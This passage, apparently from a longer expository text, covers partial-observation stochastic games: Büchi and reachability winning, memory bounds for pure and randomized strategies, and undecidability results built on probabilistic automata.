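If Player 1 cannot win the Büchi game almost surely, Player 2 has a strategy that gives a positive probability of finitely many visits to the target. In the previous section's reduction, each visit to the target sends the play to "done" with probability 1/2, and Player 1 cannot reach "done" almost surely if they cannot win the Büchi game almost surely. By the reachability theorem, Player 2 then has a strategy that avoids "done" with positive probability. The same strategy works in the Büchi game because a play with infinitely many visits avoids "done" with probability 0.

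The first claim does not extend to Büchi objectives, for which Player 1 may have no positively winning strategy even though Player 2 has no almost-surely winning one. The following game, modelled on an example in *Games on Graphs*, shows how this can happen.

Player 2 starts in the street and sees everything, while Player 1 sees only their own actions. In each round, Player 1 waits or searches a hideout. A search drives Player 2 back into the street if they are in the hideout, but lets them escape for good if they are in the street. When Player 1 waits, Player 2 can move from the street into the hideout or stay in either place. Player 1 wins if Player 2 is in the street infinitely often.

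Suppose Player 2 had an almost-surely winning strategy. If Player 1 only waited, the probability that Player 2 is in the street would have to tend to 0. Player 1 could wait until it was at most 1/4 and then search. After driving Player 2 into the street, Player 1 could wait until the probability was at most 1/8 and search again, then 1/16, and so on. Every search would find Player 2 in the hideout with probability at least

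$$\frac34 \cdot \frac78 \cdot \frac{15}{16} \cdots \approx 0.58.$$

Player 2 would then return to the street infinitely often with probability above 1/2, so the strategy does not win almost surely after all.

Player 1 has no positively winning strategy either. Against any given strategy, Player 2 can stay in the street until Player 1 searches or the chance that Player 1 will ever search is at most 1/2. If Player 1 searches, Player 2 gets away. Otherwise, Player 2 enters the hideout and has at least a 1/2 chance of staying there forever. If a later search drives Player 2 out, Player 2 does the same again, and so wins with probability 1.

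Each of these replies depends on knowing Player 1's strategy. Player 2 can still win with positive probability without knowing it, by tossing one coin before play. On heads, Player 2 always stays in the street, and on tails, they always go to the hideout. If Player 1 has a positive chance of ever searching, Player 2 has a chance to get away on heads. If Player 1 never searches, Player 2 stays hidden on tails.

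There is also no algorithm that decides whether Player 1 can win a Büchi game with positive probability. Bertrand and colleagues cite a proof by Baier, Bertrand and Größer that this problem is undecidable even if Player 1 is blind and has no opponent.

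## How much must a player remember when it cannot randomize or see its own actions?

A controller without a source of randomness must use a pure strategy. Chatterjee and Doyen argue that a controller with a pseudorandom number generator is in the same position, because an all-powerful opponent can predict the generator's output. Pure strategies can win many games, but they often need more memory than randomized ones, and sometimes more than any real machine could hold.

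Their first example fits the guarding story. Player 2 hides in the left or right room of a dark building and stays there. Each night, Player 1 searches one room. If Player 2 is there, Player 1 catches Player 2 with probability 1/2. If the room is empty, nothing happens. Player 1 is blind, so every failed search looks the same.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the states in which Player 2 is in the left and right room, respectively. After every failed search, Player 1's belief set is $\{q_1, q_2\}$. A pure strategy that depends only on the belief set therefore searches the same room every night. Player 2 is safe in the other room, so the strategy does not even win positively.

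Player 1 can win almost surely by alternating between the rooms. Every two nights include one search of the correct room, so Player 2 remains hidden for $2k$ nights with probability $2^{-k}$. Remembering only the belief set is not enough, because it does not record which room to search next.

A player that can randomize needs no memory in this game. Tossing a coin each night gives a 1/4 chance of a catch that night, so the search takes four nights on average. Alternating takes at most four nights on average, so a player with one bit of memory can do at least as well without a coin.

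The same problem can arise without an opponent. In an example from Carayol and colleagues, Player 1 is certain to reach the target by playing a, a, a, b. A pure strategy that uses only the belief set has to repeat the same two actions after its first move and succeeds with probability 1/2.

### Keeping track of what Player 1 owes

Chatterjee and Doyen first determine what Player 1 must remember beyond the belief set when the opponent sees everything. Alongside the belief set $s$, Player 1 keeps an obligation set $o \subseteq s$, which contains the states for which Player 1 must still ensure a positive chance of reaching the target. Each attempt starts with $o = s$ and is complete when $o$ is empty. Player 1 then starts another.

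They use these pairs $(s, o)$ as the states of a new game. Each round has three steps:

1. Player 1 chooses an action $a$ and a set $u$ of promised states. For every state in $o$ and every action of Player 2, $u$ must contain at least one possible next state.
2. Player 2 chooses any signal that Player 1 could now receive. Let $\gamma$ be the set of states that fit this signal.
3. Both sets change. If $T$ is the set of target states and $\mathrm{Post}_a(X)$ is the set of states that can follow a state in $X$ when Player 1 plays $a$, then

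$$s' = (\mathrm{Post}_a(s) \cap \gamma) \setminus T, \qquad o' = (\mathrm{Post}_a(o) \cap \gamma \cap u) \setminus T.$$

If $o$ was already empty, the new attempt starts with $o' = s'$.

A promise only has to come true with positive probability. If chance produces a different state, that state stays in $s$ but drops out of $o$ until the next attempt. In the search game, one attempt looks like this:

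| Night | Player 1 searches | Owed before | Promised next state | Owed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | $\{q_1, q_2\}$ | "caught" from $q_1$, $q_2$ from $q_2$ | $\{q_2\}$ |
| 2 | Right | $\{q_2\}$ | "caught" from $q_2$ | Nothing |
| 3 | Either | Nothing | None needed | $\{q_1, q_2\}$ |

If Player 1 searched only the left room, $q_2$ would remain in the obligation set forever.

The new game has no chance and no hidden information. Player 1 has an almost-surely winning pure strategy in the original game exactly when they can force $o$ to be empty infinitely often in the new one. For positive winning, it is enough for $o$ to become empty once.

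To prove this, first suppose that Player 1 has an almost-surely winning pure strategy $\sigma$. Give rank 0 to every history that has reached the target. Then repeatedly give the next rank to every history from which, whatever Player 2 does, at least one possible continuation already has a rank.

Every history that can occur under $\sigma$ has a rank. If some history had none, Player 2 would have an action there that leads only to other unranked histories, and could continue like this forever. The play would then have a positive probability of never reaching the target, so $\sigma$ would not win almost surely.

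Player 1 can therefore always promise continuations of lower rank. The largest rank in $o$ falls every round, so $o$ must become empty. Two histories that end in the same state and look alike to Player 1 have the same rank, because $\sigma$ continues the same way after both. So Player 1 does not need to know which one occurred.

This argument requires Player 2 to see everything, because Player 2 must be able to choose a different action after each history. A less informed Player 2 might have to play the same action after two histories that require different ones.

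Conversely, suppose Player 1 can keep emptying $o$ in the new game. Both players see everything in that game, so a memoryless strategy is enough. No pair can occur twice within an attempt, so each attempt lasts at most $N$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of pairs. If $r$ is the smallest positive transition probability, all the promises in an attempt come true with probability at least $r^N$. Repeated attempts therefore succeed almost surely.

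In a game with $n$ states, each state can be outside $s$, in $s$ only, or in both $s$ and $o$, so there are at most $3^n$ pairs $(s, o)$. Player 1 needs at most one memory state per pair. For positive winning, $o$ alone is enough, which reduces the bound to $2^n$. For 10 states that all look alike to Player 1, the bounds are 59,049 and 1,024. If Player 1 can tell five of them from the other five, the bounds fall to $2 \cdot 3^5 = 486$ and $2 \cdot 2^5 = 64$.

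An algorithm can solve the new game in time polynomial in its size. Since the new game is exponentially larger than the original, this takes time exponential in the size of the original. Deciding whether a winning pure strategy exists is EXPTIME-complete for both almost-sure and positive winning. Allowing randomized strategies makes positive winning easier to decide, but not almost-sure winning.

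### How hidden chance replaces a coin

Now suppose Player 1 sees everything and Player 2 sees only part. If Player 1 can randomize, they need no memory to win a reachability game positively or almost surely. Otherwise, they may need a lot of memory, even though they always know the state.

One thing Player 1 may have to remember is what Player 2 knows. Suppose a blind Player 2 has to name the room that Player 1 is in, and Player 1 wins if the answer is wrong. Before that, Player 2 chooses between two lotteries:

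- Lottery a sends Player 1 to the left room with probability 1/2, and otherwise lets Player 1 choose a room.
- Lottery b sends Player 1 to the right room with probability 1/2, and otherwise lets Player 1 choose a room.

After lottery a, Player 1 should choose the right room, since Player 2 would otherwise know that Player 1 was in the left one. After lottery b, Player 1 should choose the left room. Player 1 makes this choice in the same state after either lottery, so it has to remember which one took place. If a correct answer restarts the game, Player 1 wins almost surely.

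Player 1 may also need to remember the results of earlier random events that Player 2 did not see. Suppose both players name a bit in each of $n$ rounds, and Player 1's bit must always differ from Player 2's. Player 2 is blind but may know Player 1's strategy, so it can match any fixed sequence of bits, as in the matching game.

But suppose the game first tosses a coin that only Player 1 sees. Player 1 can name 0 after heads and 1 after tails. Player 2 cannot tell the two histories apart and must name the same bit in both, so Player 1 gets through the first round in one of them. For Player 2, the coin toss has the same effect as a random draw by Player 1.

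One toss is enough for only one round, because Player 1 survives that round in a single history, and Player 2 can work out which bit Player 1 names next in that history. Two tosses give four histories. In the first round, Player 1 can name 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so it survives in at least two. It can then split those between 0 and 1 in the second round and survive in at least one.

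In general, if there are $k$ histories that Player 2 cannot tell apart, Player 1 can guarantee that $\lfloor k/2 \rfloor$ of them survive a round, but no more, because Player 2 can always name the bit that Player 1 uses in at least half of them. Player 1 therefore needs $2^n$ histories to get through $n$ rounds. For 10 rounds, Player 1 must remember the results of 10 coin tosses, which takes 1,024 memory states.

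The number of indistinguishable histories thus acts as a counter, and each naming round halves it. Chatterjee and Doyen also show how a game can make Player 1 increase such a counter by 1 at a time. Player 1 starts with one history and sees a new coin toss, then both players name a bit. If Player 1 names 0 after heads and 1 after tails, the bits differ in one of the resulting histories and match in the other. One of these histories goes into the counter, and the other returns to the start for the next toss. Each repetition therefore adds 1, except that Player 1 can add 2 at the end by giving up the history that would have returned.

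### Counting up to a tower of exponentials

Chatterjee and Doyen combine several counters in a single game. Chance puts the play on one of $n$ tracks, and only Player 1 sees which. At the end, Player 2 names a track, and Player 1 wins if the play is on it. Player 1 therefore needs at least one surviving history on every track, because Player 2 could safely name a track that had none.

Each track has its own counter. The game goes through $n$ stages, from stage $n$ down to stage 1. Every repetition in stage $i$ adds 1 to counter $i$ and halves all higher-numbered counters, rounding down. Lower-numbered counters stay at 0. After stage 1, one more naming round halves all the counters.

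Player 1 decides how long each stage lasts but must end it with an action that Player 2 can see. Each stage must therefore last equally long on every track, or Player 2 could use the timing to rule out some tracks.

With four counters, we can find the necessary values by working backwards. The last halving must leave at least 1 in every counter, so each must be at least 2 at the end of stage 1. Counter 1 grows only in stage 1, so that stage needs two repetitions. These halve the other counters twice, so those must start the stage at $2 \cdot 2^2 = 8$.

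Stage 2 therefore needs eight repetitions to bring counter 2 up to 8. Since these halve counters 3 and 4 eight times, both have to start stage 2 at $8 \cdot 2^8 = 2{,}048$. In general, if one stage needs $k$ repetitions, the stage before it needs

$$k \cdot 2^k.$$

| After | Repetitions in this stage | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 | Counter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 4 | $2^{2059}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2^{2059}$ |
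| Stage 3 | $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ | 0 | 0 | $2^{11}$ | $2^{11}$ |
| Stage 2 | $2^3 = 8$ | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stage 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Last halving | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number $2^{2059}$ has 620 digits. With a fifth counter, the number of repetitions needed in the first stage would have about $2 \cdot 10^{619}$ digits. Every further counter adds another exponential, while the description of the game grows only polynomially. Player 1 therefore needs non-elementary memory.

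This holds for both positive and almost-sure winning. The play returns to the start after each failed attempt, so a strategy that gives Player 1 the same positive chance of success on every attempt wins almost surely. A player who can randomize would win almost surely without memory by choosing among all actions with equal probability.

Chatterjee and Doyen call the result surprising because closely related games need so much less memory:

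| Game | Memory for positive winning |
|---|---|
| Pure Player 1 sees everything, Player 2 sees part | Non-elementary |
| The same, but Player 1 can randomize | None |
| The same, but the rules involve no chance | None |
| The same, but Player 2 also sees everything | None |
| Pure Player 1 sees part, Player 2 sees everything | Exponential |

If the rules involve no chance, Player 2 can predict the entire play from Player 1's pure strategy, so hiding the state from Player 2 does not help Player 1. If Player 2 sees everything, they can tell all histories apart. Player 1 can exploit Player 2's uncertainty about the history only if chance creates different histories that Player 2 cannot tell apart. Giving Player 1 better information, or Player 2 worse information, can therefore make more games winnable, but Player 1 needs an enormous memory to win some of them.

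### When Player 1 has enough histories

A tower of exponentials is also enough memory for a pure player who sees everything. If Player 1 has $m$ actions and there are $m$ histories in the same state that Player 2 cannot tell apart, Player 1 can play a different action after each one, which has the same effect as choosing among the actions at random. Simulating a randomized strategy for $t$ rounds takes $m^t$ histories.

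A randomized strategy that can win positively in a game with $n$ states can do so within $2^n$ rounds. A pure player who has

$$K_1 = m^{2^n}$$

histories in a state from which the randomized strategy wins can therefore win too. With two actions and five states, $K_1$ is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

The algorithm follows the number of histories in each state and replaces a large enough number by a symbol for "enough". What counts as enough depends on how long the supply has to last. While one counter grows to $K_1$, which can take $K_1$ rounds, another may shrink by a factor of $m$ every round. The other counter therefore needs to start at

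$$K_2 = K_1 \cdot m^{K_1}.$$

The next threshold has to cover the time needed to reach $K_2$, and so on. There are at most $n$ counters, so the thresholds form a tower whose height is at most proportional to $n$. Above the highest threshold, the exact numbers no longer matter. This leaves a finite game that an algorithm can solve, in which both players see everything.

The problem is therefore decidable, although the algorithm's running time is also non-elementary. Chatterjee and Doyen leave open how much time the problem requires. The memory bound does not settle this, because a much faster algorithm might be able to tell whether a strategy exists even when the strategy itself needs a huge memory.

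Player 1 has one more difficulty when it must win almost surely. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two cups a ball is under, and only Player 1 sees the result. In each round, Player 1 can reshuffle the cups or make Player 2 guess. A wrong guess wins the game for Player 1, and a right one leaves the ball where it is.

If Player 1 always asks for a guess, they win with positive probability but not almost surely, because Player 2 can name the left cup every time and has a 1/2 chance of always being right. To win almost surely, Player 1 has to reshuffle between guesses so that each new guess has a 1/2 chance of being wrong.

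The general solution works the same way. At regular intervals, Player 1 acts as if Player 2 had just learned the state, and starts a strategy that wins with positive probability even then. Player 1 also avoids states from which no such strategy exists. Each attempt then succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability, however lucky Player 2's earlier guesses were.

### When neither player sees everything

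In two-sided games, a pure player who can win positively or almost surely can do so with finite memory. The main step is to show that a positively winning strategy has a positive chance of reaching the target within some fixed number $N$ of rounds. Chatterjee and Doyen prove this by contradiction, as do Carayol and colleagues.

Suppose that, for every $N$, Player 2 has a pure strategy that is certain to avoid the target for $N$ rounds. Player 2 has finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these strategies start with the same action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on how to play the second round, and so on. These shared choices form a single strategy that avoids the target forever, which contradicts the assumption that Player 1 wins positively.

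Player 1 therefore has to follow the original strategy for only $N$ rounds, which takes finite memory. For almost-sure winning, Player 1 repeats such attempts while avoiding belief sets from which it could no longer win almost surely.

The proof gives no upper bound on $N$. An algorithm could try $N = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and check all pure strategies of each length. It would eventually find a positively winning strategy if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. Both papers leave open whether the general two-sided problem is decidable for pure strategies.

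### Why invisible actions are no better than pure strategies

For almost-sure reachability, Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the problem for a player who can randomize but cannot see which action was drawn is equivalent to the problem for a player restricted to pure strategies. An algorithm for either problem would therefore also solve the other.

Requiring Player 1 to play every action twice turns a problem about pure strategies into one about invisible actions. The game stores the first action without showing it to Player 1. If the second action matches the first, the game continues as in the original; otherwise, Player 1 loses.

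Suppose Player 1 chooses the first action at random from two possibilities, without seeing the result. Player 1 then doesn't know which action to repeat, so any next action is wrong with positive probability. An almost-surely winning strategy can therefore never randomize, and the only way to win is to play each action twice. If Player 1 could see the action, they could repeat it and would still benefit from randomizing.

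The construction for the opposite direction lets Player 1 choose a non-empty set of actions instead of a single action, and the game then draws one action from that set, each with equal probability. If the actions are L and R, for example, the new choices are {L}, {R} and {L, R}. A pure strategy in the new game corresponds to a randomized strategy with invisible actions in the original game.

Equal probabilities are enough because Player 1 needs only finite memory. Once Player 1 fixes a finite-memory strategy, Player 2 faces a POMDP, and whether Player 1 wins almost surely depends only on which transitions are possible. Since $m$ actions have $2^m - 1$ non-empty sets of actions, this conversion is exponential in the number of actions but polynomial in the number of states.

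The equivalence does not extend to positive winning. A player who picks uniformly among all actions repeats the right one with positive probability, whether or not they can see it. Such a player needs no memory to win positively, while a pure player may need memory the size of a tower of exponentials.

For almost-sure winning, strategies with invisible actions can need memory that grows as a tower of exponentials, just as pure strategies can. The original counter game is one-sided because Player 1 sees everything. The version with repeated actions is two-sided because it hides the stored action from Player 1. This explains how a two-sided game can require non-elementary memory even though Player 1 would need none if they saw the full state.

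### The error in the 2009 paper

In their 2009 conference paper, Gripon and Serre claimed that their search through strategies based on belief sets also works when players do not see their own actions.

The search game with repeated actions is a counterexample. Suppose Player 1 must name a room twice before searching it, and naming two different rooms lets Player 2 escape for good, so Player 1 cannot randomize safely. The belief set before each new search is always $\{q_1, q_2\}$, so a strategy that uses only belief sets would have to search the same room every time. The 2009 algorithm would therefore find no winning strategy, even though Player 1 can win almost surely by alternating rooms from one search to the next.

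The counter game shows that slightly more memory would not have fixed the proof. Gripon and Serre acknowledge the mistake in their corrected version, which assumes that players see their own actions.

Chatterjee and Doyen also correct a remark they made without proof in a 2007 paper with two other researchers, that the results for one-sided games would carry over easily to invisible actions. If Player 2 sees everything, the problem is indeed still EXPTIME-complete, and exponential memory is enough. But Player 1 has to remember the obligation set as well as the belief set.

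These results are consistent with the doubly exponential algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues for two-sided games, because the players in those games see their own actions or, in the version with general strategies, can randomize their memory. A player who randomizes their memory can store a random action before playing it, as in the game of repeated bits.

Storing the action takes only a little more memory than seeing it. For each belief set, the machine needs one memory state per action it might have stored. With $n$ game states and $m$ actions, $m \cdot 2^n$ memory states are enough for almost-sure winning.

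The tower arises only if the machine updates its memory deterministically and so has no record of a random draw unless the game reports it. Two players with the same information about the state can therefore need vastly different amounts of memory, depending only on whether they can store the result of a random draw.

### An opponent who knows more than Player 1

An opponent who sees all of Player 1's signals but may not know the state falls between one who sees everything and one with unrelated information. Carayol and colleagues show that deciding whether Player 1 has a winning pure strategy against such an opponent is 2EXPTIME-complete. If Player 1 can randomize, deciding whether it can win almost surely is only EXPTIME-complete.

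The algorithm builds a new game in which the state is Player 2's belief set, and Player 2 sees this state. Once Player 1 has fixed a pure strategy, Player 2 can work out every action of Player 1 from the signals that both receive, and can therefore compute the belief set exactly. The targets in the new game are all belief sets that contain a target state of the original game.

Positive winning always happens within a fixed number of rounds, so it depends only on which transitions are possible. The new game can therefore drop the original probabilities and give every possible next belief set the same probability.

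The opponent now sees everything, and an exponential-time method can solve the new game. But a game with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ belief sets, so the total time is doubly exponential in $n$. The memory needed for a winning strategy is also at most doubly exponential.

For almost-sure Büchi objectives, the algorithm again eliminates belief sets of Player 1. It removes those from which Player 1 cannot reach the target with positive probability while keeping their belief set among the remaining sets. The same method works for almost-sure reachability.

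To prove the matching lower bound, Carayol and colleagues adapt the earlier Turing machine proof for randomized strategies, but reverse the roles. Player 1 describes the tape, and Player 2 secretly checks it and can accuse Player 1 of a mistake. If the accusation is correct, the computation restarts, and if it is false, Player 1 wins.

The known results below are for pure strategies with positive reachability, almost-sure reachability or almost-sure Büchi objectives. Other objectives can be undecidable even against an opponent who sees everything.

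| What the players see | Deciding whether Player 1 has a winning pure strategy |
|---|---|
| Player 2 sees everything | EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 2 sees Player 1's signals, but not always the state | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 1 sees everything | Decidable in non-elementary time |
| No assumption about who knows more | Left open |

### Memory by information and randomization

The next table, based on one by Chatterjee and Doyen, shows how much memory Player 1 may need for a reachability objective. It assumes that Player 1's memory updates are deterministic. "Tower" means that non-elementary memory is sometimes necessary and always enough. "Tower or more" means that finite memory is always enough, but nobody has given an upper bound on its size.

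If Player 1 sees everything and can randomize, the belief set contains only the current state, so Player 1 needs no memory. It then makes no difference whether Player 1 sees their own actions, because a memoryless strategy does not use past actions.

| What the players see | Winning | Randomized, visible actions | Randomized, invisible actions | Pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 sees everything | Positive | None | None | Exponential, more than the belief set |
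| Player 2 sees everything | Almost-sure | Exponential, belief set | Exponential, more than the belief set | Exponential, more than the belief set |
| Player 1 sees everything | Positive | None | None | Tower |
| Player 1 sees everything | Almost-sure | None | None | Tower |
| Both see only part | Positive | None | None | Tower or more |
| Both see only part | Almost-sure | Exponential, belief set | Tower or more | Tower or more |

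## Which winning conditions make the problem undecidable?

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, gives the right answer for every input. For some objectives, whether Player 1 can win is undecidable even when Player 1 has no opponent.

Suppose Player 1 has to keep crossing a street without seeing or hearing the traffic. One car is approaching at the start and again after every crossing. Each round, Player 1 waits or crosses. If they wait and the car has not yet passed, it passes with probability 1/2. If they cross before it has passed, it hits them and they lose. Player 1 wins by crossing infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective. Player 2 has only one action, so they cannot influence the game.

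After $k$ rounds of waiting, the car is still coming with probability $2^{-k}$. If Player 1 waits $k_i$ rounds before crossing number $i$, they win with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-k_i}\right).$$

Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2009) study this product in *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words*, using a two-state machine. If Player 1 waits at least one round before each crossing, the product is positive exactly when the risks $2^{-k_i}$ have a finite sum. If Player 1 always waits 10 rounds, each crossing carries a risk of 1/1,024, so the chance of surviving falls to 1/2 after about 710 crossings and tends to 0. If Player 1 instead waits one round before the first crossing, two before the second, and so on, they survive forever with probability about 0.29.

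We cannot distinguish these two strategies by belief sets, because Player 1's belief set is {car, clear} after one round of waiting and stays the same however long Player 1 waits.

The exact probabilities matter too. Suppose Player 1 waits one round before each of the first two crossings, two rounds before each of the next four, three before each of the next eight, and so on. The group with $k$ rounds of waiting has $2^k$ crossings, each with a risk of $2^{-k}$. Player 1 survives each group with probability below 0.37, so they almost surely lose. But if the car passes with probability 3/4 in each round, the risk per crossing is $4^{-k}$, and the same strategy wins with probability 0.34. Both versions have the same possible transitions and belief sets.

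Baier and colleagues prove that any change in this probability changes which strategies win positively. If Player 1 could see the state, whether they could win positively would depend only on which transitions are possible.

### When a strategy is a word

The street game is a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a sequence of letters and moves to a random state after each one. The letters are Player 1's actions. A blind player has nothing to react to, so a pure strategy is an infinite word, such as "wait, cross, wait, wait, cross, …". Randomizing would not help, because Player 1 has no opponent.

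Baier and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton has an infinite word on which it visits the target states infinitely often with positive probability. Positive winning is therefore undecidable for Büchi objectives, even if Player 1 is blind and Player 2 has a single action. The general problem, which allows more signals and actions, includes these games and so is undecidable too.

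Baier and colleagues derive their result from an undecidable problem about finite words. A 2010 theorem by Gimbert and Oualhadj allows a shorter proof. They showed that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some finite words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An automaton accepts a word if it ends in one of certain states after reading it.

We can use this theorem by replacing the car with such an automaton. Before each crossing, Player 1 plays a finite word. If the automaton accepts the word, the crossing succeeds and the automaton restarts. Otherwise, Player 1 loses. If the automaton accepts the $i$-th word with probability $p_i$, Player 1 wins with probability $p_1 p_2 p_3 \cdots$.

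For example, if no word has an acceptance probability above 0.99, this product is 0. But if acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1, Player 1 can choose words with $p_i \ge 1 - 1/(i+1)^2$ and win with probability at least 1/2, by the same calculation as in Hide-or-Run. An algorithm for positive Büchi winning would therefore solve the problem that Gimbert and Oualhadj proved undecidable.

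Almost-sure winning is undecidable for co-Büchi objectives. Player 1 needs a word that almost surely visits certain states only finitely often. No such word exists exactly when every word has a positive probability of visiting those states infinitely often. Baier and colleagues prove that this condition is also undecidable.

The proof constructs, for every automaton, a complement in which a word wins with positive probability exactly when it does not in the original. The original has no winning word exactly when every word wins in the complement, so an algorithm that decides whether every word wins would also decide whether any word wins. The construction first produces an automaton in which every word wins with probability 0 or 1. Reversing the original's objective would not be enough, because a word that wins with probability 1/2 would win with positive probability in both automata.

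According to *Alternating Tree Automata with Qualitative Semantics* (2020), almost-sure co-Büchi winning is undecidable even for simple automata, in which every random choice is a fair coin toss. The undecidability therefore does not depend on unusual probabilities.

Swapping the two winning modes makes both problems decidable. *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (2011) reports that, for a blind player without an opponent, the almost-sure Büchi and positive co-Büchi problems are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using polynomial memory.

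To satisfy a co-Büchi condition with positive probability, Player 1 needs only one successful bet that the play has reached a state from which they can avoid the bad states forever. Gripon and Serre show that finite memory is enough for this. In the street game, Player 1 must make infinitely many bets and win them all.

### Positive safety without a coin

For a player who cannot randomize, even positive winning with a safety objective is undecidable. Carayol and colleagues prove this with a version of Hide-or-Run in which Player 1 is blind and Player 2 sees everything. In the original game, Player 1 has to wait with probabilities that approach 1 but never equal it. A pure player cannot make such random choices directly, so the new game provides a probabilistic automaton that can make them. Each round has three steps:

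1. Player 2 chooses to hide or run, and the game stores this choice without showing it to Player 1.
2. Player 1 plays a finite word followed by "stop".
3. If the automaton accepts the word, this counts as waiting. Otherwise, it counts as throwing the snowball.

If the automaton accepts the word for round $i$ with probability $p_i$, Player 1 waits with that probability. Player 1 can win with positive probability only if every $p_i$ is below 1 and the product of all the $p_i$ is positive, so the $p_i$ must approach 1.

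Conversely, if the automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, Player 1 can again choose words with $p_i \ge 1 - 1/(i+1)^2$. To keep every probability below 1, the automaton can start with a wait for a car, as in the street game, which adds a risk that Player 1 can make arbitrarily small but not zero.

Player 1 can still keep Player 2 from getting home by never playing "stop", because the round then never ends. The game therefore lets Player 2 accuse Player 1 of stalling, as a third option. After an accusation, Player 1 is permanently safe once they play "stop", but in every round before that they lose with probability 1/2.

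After an accusation, Player 1 survives with probability 1/1,024 if they play ten more letters before "stop", which is enough to win positively, but they almost surely lose if they never play "stop" again. Because Player 1's pure strategy is a fixed word, Player 2 has a strategy of hiding until the last "stop" and then making an accusation, so Player 1 has to play "stop" infinitely often. Player 1 can win positively exactly when the automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which no algorithm can decide.

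The same proof covers positive co-Büchi winning. Once a play in this game enters the forbidden states, it stays there, so a play visits them finitely often exactly when it never visits them.

With one coin toss, Player 1 could win with probability at least 1/2, whatever words the automaton accepts. On heads, Player 1 never plays "stop". On tails, Player 1 plays it immediately after Player 2's first choice. If Player 2 hides or runs, Player 1 is safe on heads because the round never ends. If Player 2 makes an accusation, Player 1 is safe on tails. Player 2 can no longer time the accusation because they don't know how the coin fell.

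When players can randomize and see their own actions, it is decidable whether Player 1 can win a safety or co-Büchi objective with positive probability. By the determinacy result for Büchi objectives, Player 1 can do so exactly when Player 2 cannot win the opposing Büchi objective almost surely. The algorithm of Bertrand and colleagues checks this regardless of which player is better informed.

### Restricting Player 1 to finite memory

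To win the street game, Player 1 has to wait longer and longer, which takes infinite memory. A deterministic machine with $N$ memory states can wait at most $N$ rounds before a crossing, because it would otherwise repeat a memory state and wait forever. Player 1 then has a probability of at least $2^{-N}$ of being hit at every crossing, and a car eventually hits Player 1 with probability 1.

Since a real controller has finite memory, it is natural to ask only whether Player 1 has a winning finite-memory strategy. In the street game they don't, although they can win with infinite memory.

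Nain and Vardi prove in *Solving Partial-Information Stochastic Parity Games* that, for any parity objective, it is decidable whether Player 1 has a finite-memory strategy that wins almost surely. Player 1 has partial observation, while Player 2 sees everything and has unlimited memory. Once Player 1 has chosen a finite-memory strategy, Player 2 faces a fully observed game without an opponent, so if Player 2 can prevent an almost-sure win, Player 2 can do so with finite memory.

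When both players use finite memory, there are finitely many combinations of game state and memory states. The play almost surely enters a set of combinations that it never leaves, and visits every combination in that set infinitely often. Player 1 wins almost surely exactly when the smallest priority in every such set that the play can reach is even. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so the exact probabilities no longer matter.

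There are still infinitely many finite-memory strategies. Nain and Vardi represent each one as an infinite tree that gives Player 1's action after every sequence of observations. They then build a tree automaton, a finite machine that reads such trees, to accept the strategies that Player 2 can defeat. The automaton's complement accepts the winning strategies, and an algorithm checks whether it accepts any tree. The complement can be exponentially larger than the original automaton, and the check takes exponential time in the complement's size, so the total time is doubly exponential. The bound is also doubly exponential if Player 1 can randomize.

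Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, reduce this to exponential time and extend the result to positive winning. They replace every random event with a short exchange between Player 2 and a new player who helps Player 1. Whichever of them chooses the outcome, the play then visits a priority that favours the other side. The resulting game has no random events and is only polynomially larger than the original.

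| Game | Does Player 1 have a winning finite-memory strategy? | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has no opponent | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| Player 2 sees everything | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| Both see only part, and Player 2 has unlimited memory | Undecidable | At least non-elementary |
| Both see only part, and Player 2 has finite memory | Left open | At least non-elementary |

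The table covers both almost-sure and positive winning with parity objectives. In the third row, limiting Player 1's memory does not make the problem decidable, because Player 1 may have only one action. We must then decide whether a partly informed Player 2 with unlimited memory can defeat the objective, which is again the problem of Baier and colleagues.

### Revealing the state again and again

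A different approach is to limit how long Player 1 can remain uncertain. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, study two such conditions for POMDPs, in which Player 1 has no opponent:

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, whatever strategy Player 1 uses, their belief set almost surely shrinks to a single state infinitely often.
- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every transition to a new state has a positive chance of producing a signal that identifies that state.

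Under weak revelation, Player 1 may need exponentially many rounds to learn the state. In a POMDP with $n$ states whose positive transition probabilities are all at least $p$, Player 1 learns the state within $2^n - 1$ rounds with probability at least $p^{2^n-1}$. Belly and colleagues also give an example with $n+2$ states in which Player 1 cannot learn it sooner.

Weak revelation is not enough for all parity objectives. An example from their paper can be retold as a milder street game, in which a collision only sends Player 1 to hospital for a round. Player 1 can now hear new cars arrive. In each round of waiting, a new car arrives with probability 1/2. Otherwise, the round is silent, and a car that is still coming passes with probability 1/2. Player 1 wins by crossing safely infinitely often and going to hospital only finitely often. This is a parity objective with priority 1 for the hospital,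 2 for a safe crossing and 3 for everything else.

The game is weakly revealing because Player 1 knows the state whenever they hear a new car. They can win almost surely by waiting for $i$ silent rounds in a row before the $i$-th crossing. That crossing causes a collision with probability $2^{-i}$, so the expected number of collisions in the whole game is 1. The number of collisions is therefore finite with probability 1.

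But no finite-memory strategy wins, and the belief set is again the same after a short silence as after a long one. Belly and colleagues replace the car with a probabilistic automaton to show that almost-sure and positive winning are both undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs with priorities 1, 2 and 3.

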